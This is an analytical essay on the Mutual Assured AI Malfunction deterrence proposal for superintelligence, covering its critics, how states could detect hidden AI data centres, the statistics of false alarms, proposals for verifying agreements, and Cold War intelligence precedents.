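In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment at Norsk Hydro's plant that made heavy water for Germany. American bombers attacked the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. By then Germany had long since given up trying to build a bomb during the war. Sabotage in peacetime might start a war, a risk the Allies did not face because they were already fighting Germany.

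### The MAIM proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta.

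The argument starts from superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that could overcome even its rivals' nuclear forces. The quickest route to superintelligence would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.

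A rival would be in danger whether the leading state kept control of such a system or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They also think sabotage is much easier than defence. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that expects sabotage to stop its project has less reason to start it.

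Their ladder of escalation begins with spying and moves on to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To prevent misunderstandings, they want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors.

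A state relying on nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a state acts before a rival's project succeeds, so it has to know that the project exists, that it is more than an ordinary commercial one, and roughly how close it is to success.

### Seeing a rival's progress in time

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that states could learn all this reliably. A false alarm could lead one state to attack a harmless project. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. A state that missed a real programme would have no chance to respond.

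He makes four objections. Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because they miss advances in method like DeepSeek's. Progress may come too suddenly for spies to report it. Research is hard to monitor because it takes place at many sites, including at least a dozen American laboratories. Finally, the spying that MAIM requires could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also steal its methods.

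Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to Arnold and other critics in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would misjudge each other anyway, but a government that has planned and announced a policy of sabotage is more likely to act on a mistake. The policy therefore has to improve visibility enough to make up for that risk. They say inspections and agreed escalation ladders would do this, which depends on rivals accepting them.

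They say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. This is a reasonable answer to Arnold's most extreme case, a takeoff lasting days or hours. But a rival can't disrupt a project until it finds it. If a recursion takes six months, and a rival needs three months to notice it and two more to confirm the evidence and decide what to do, it has one month left to act.

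The objection about many sites is weaker for the largest projects, since few organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, but it becomes stronger if better algorithms let smaller laboratories catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy even when the stakes are low. MAIM might therefore add little spying, although the victim still can't tell whether a spy came to measure its progress or to steal its work.

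### Red lines and the strength of the threat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. The threatening state must also have the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take harms and benefits into account.

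Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this comes very late in the process, and that companies will approach it gradually, so no single step will clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid.

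That example supports their argument less than they suggest, because vague threats work best when both sides would recognise a serious violation. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a company could automate the last tenth of its research without any visible change outside its offices.

MIRI also finds the proposal's argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But if, without inspections, a state can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line, it can't credibly threaten to punish the crossing. It could threaten to attack on suspicion alone, but that would make false alarms far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja do not really answer this. They say fear of an uncontrolled race would lead states to accept transparency, but then the inspections would come from a negotiated exchange, and the threat of sabotage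 would be only one reason to agree to it.

People also disagree about how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI expects it mostly to delay AI projects, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI's essay also reports that sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them in two tabletop exercises, though so few games are weak evidence.

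*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, assesses the proposal. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, it argues that a state that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage. This is convincing for covert interference, which would set the target back some months. It is less convincing for physical attacks, because a state that stops voluntarily keeps its chips and can use them for something else.

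Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Delay can also matter a lot if the race is close. These are good reasons to think sabotage would affect a race, but they don't establish the original claim that it would deter states from trying.

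In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared the idea unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise one of their objections as the difficulty of knowing who carried out an attack, and reply that this doesn't matter because a project fails whoever sabotages it. But they also say that early, mild attacks would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. A developer could miss that warning by mistaking the sabotage for a software fault, or misread it by blaming the wrong country.

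Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. The right description depends on whether the target is seeking dominance, which the attacker may not know.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Both are easier to see than automated research, but a line there would also stop many harmless uses of AI. Some RAND researchers would rather make a country less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict through resilience, so that a state has less to fear if a rival develops AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurance. Mitre (2025), in his Senate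 subcommittee testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, urged the American government to plan for a technological surprise in which China gets ahead.

Resilience does no harm if the secret project doesn't exist, and it still helps if spies miss a real one. But it would not be enough if superintelligence could overcome any defence, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

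### What outsiders can observe

A state looking for a secret AI project can combine several kinds of evidence.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and where the buyers put them |
| Electricity | A large load that hardly varies between day and night | Small sites, and sites with their own generators |
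| Satellite images | New buildings and cooling equipment | What the computers inside are doing |
| Staff movements | Well-known specialists leaving their posts | People who change projects without changing employer |
| A stop in publications | A new wish for secrecy | The reason for it, which may be commercial |
| Informants | The purpose of a project | Anything the informant doesn't know or hides |

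Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment is the best sign of a large data centre when seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out in *How to Catch a GPU* how this sign becomes weaker as a site gets smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, so large cooling equipment on such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. One program that searches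 satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that satellites could easily detect undeclared data centres. That is roughly true of large sites that nobody has tried to hide, but smaller sites could be harder to spot. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would need only two or three megawatts.

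Electricity records have a similar limit. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A state could also generate the power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

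None of the physical signs would reveal a better algorithm. If a laboratory found a method that needed a tenth of the computing, its electricity use and buildings might not change. Only its staff, documents or the behaviour of its models could reveal the discovery. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical surveillance cheap and flood analysts with noise and disinformation.

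Secret use of a known data centre is also hard to detect from physical signs. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. A company that runs 100,000 chips for a public chatbot could divert 10,000 of them to a secret project without putting up a new building that a satellite could find.

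### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

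Koopmanschap and Barten also try to use chip sales to set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, so they put the limit on the order of a million chips, the number left unaccounted for.

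This limit may not hold, because a government could build a secret project from chips that outsiders have already counted as belonging to its own companies. Outsiders can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and the sites Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the total. But most of the million untraced chips probably belong to many ordinary buyers, so nobody is likely to have gathered them all in one place.

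In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, mainly because most are in giant data centres and sales records lead to the rest. By Epoch's count, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

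Smuggled chips could supply a smaller project. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would be unlikely to win a race against an open national project without a much better algorithm. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an open American project could use about 27 million H100-equivalents, and the hidden site would have less than half of one per cent of that. But running for 100 days, the site would still provide about 90 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. If every declared project had stopped under an agreement, such a site could gradually overtake them.

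### False alarms among suspicious sites

Suppose analysts have a list of 20 suspicious sites, and exactly one contains a secret project. Their test detects a real project 80% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of harmless sites. On average, it will flag 0.8 sites with a project and 1.9 harmless ones (10% of 19), so a flagged site contains the project only about 30% of the time (0.8 divided by 2.7).

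Better data can improve this in different ways.

| Test | Chance that a flagged site is real | Chance of missing the real site |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 30% | 20% |
| Detection improves to 95% | 33% | 5% |
| False alarms fall to 2% | 68% | 20% |
| A second, independent test of the original quality must also flag the site | 77% | 36% |

Detecting more of the real projects hardly makes a flag more believable, because most flags come from harmless sites. Reducing false alarms helps much more. Adding a second test helps most, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. A satellite image and a customs record probably won't both flag the same harmless factory, as two satellites looking for cooling towers would. Requiring both tests to agree also makes a real project easier to miss.

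The example assumes that a secret project exists. If the analysts think there is only a 20% chance that any of the sites is real, a site flagged by the original test is real about 7% of the time.

How sure a government needs to be that a suspected site is real depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that it would lose 100 points if a rival succeeded, that sabotaging a real site would prevent this half the time, and that it would lose 30 points from retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the site is at least 60% likely to be real. A 30% chance would justify asking for an inspection but not an attack. If the government instead believes it would lose 1,000 points, because its survival is at stake, the threshold falls to 6%. It would then attack on a 30% chance, and be wrong 70% of the time. MAIM's threat is believable if governments think a rival's superintelligence would endanger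 their survival, but that belief also makes them more willing to act on poor evidence.

### Proposals for verification

Inspection could provide the second test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what V3 took, and monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Satellites cannot find a cluster that small, so such an agreement would have to track the chips.

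Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals and divide the work into three tasks. One is tracking new chips, which is feasible because few companies supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that chips report their own location by timing signals from known landmarks, though someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

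Inspectors would also have to check what declared data centres do. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic outside the chips, and rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it produces the recorded result. Rerunning would expose a false record, but inspectors, like embedded evaluators, would need complete records of the chips' use to catch an undeclared run. If they still had doubts, they could have the site switched off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms and looking for implausible claims, such as an AI company saying it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

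Inspectors would still have to find chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first as the computing needed for dangerous AI falls. Satellites, suppliers' records and rewards for whistleblowers would all help, but none reliably finds small sites. If inspectors control new chips well, the danger should shrink because the secret project can't replace its hidden chips as they age.

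Koopmanschap and Barten examine only whether the methods could work technically, and do not say how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, which would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. An inspector who learns enough to rule out a secret project may also learn how the company trains its models. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code and report only whether the site was following the rules. They call this speculative, and both countries would first have to agree that nobody had tampered with the AI system.

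### The missile gap and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Two such searches during the Cold War ended very differently. One concerned the missile gap, the US Air Force's overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and found few signs of the missiles. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could have been elsewhere.

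A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it covers most of the possible places. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a hidden force exists. If they search 15% of the territory and find nothing, their estimate falls only to 46%. If they search 90% and find nothing, the estimate falls to 9%.

In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, and that one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961 the official American estimate was still that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 missile launchers. By September, after more satellite pictures, the estimate was 10 to 25, much closer to the true figure of four. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, also reported that there were few missiles, but the satellite pictures were evidence that didn't depend on trusting him.

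The Soviet biological weapons programme led to the opposite mistake. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspection. The treaty came into force in 1975. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which appeared to make medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

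Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, about 20 years after it began to expand despite the Biological Weapons Convention.

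Satellite photographs could settle the argument about missiles because a launch site is large, hard to move and has no civilian use. Photographs of Biopreparat's buildings could not show whether the fermenters inside were producing vaccines or anthrax. A new data centre with a million chips is about as hard to hide as a missile site. A secret training run in a declared data centre is more like Biopreparat's work, and a government would probably need inspectors or an informant to find it.

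President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but many Soviet scientists thought this was a trick. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he inspected the American sites himself and found nothing. This mistaken belief had helped to justify the Soviet programme, which the United States had missed.
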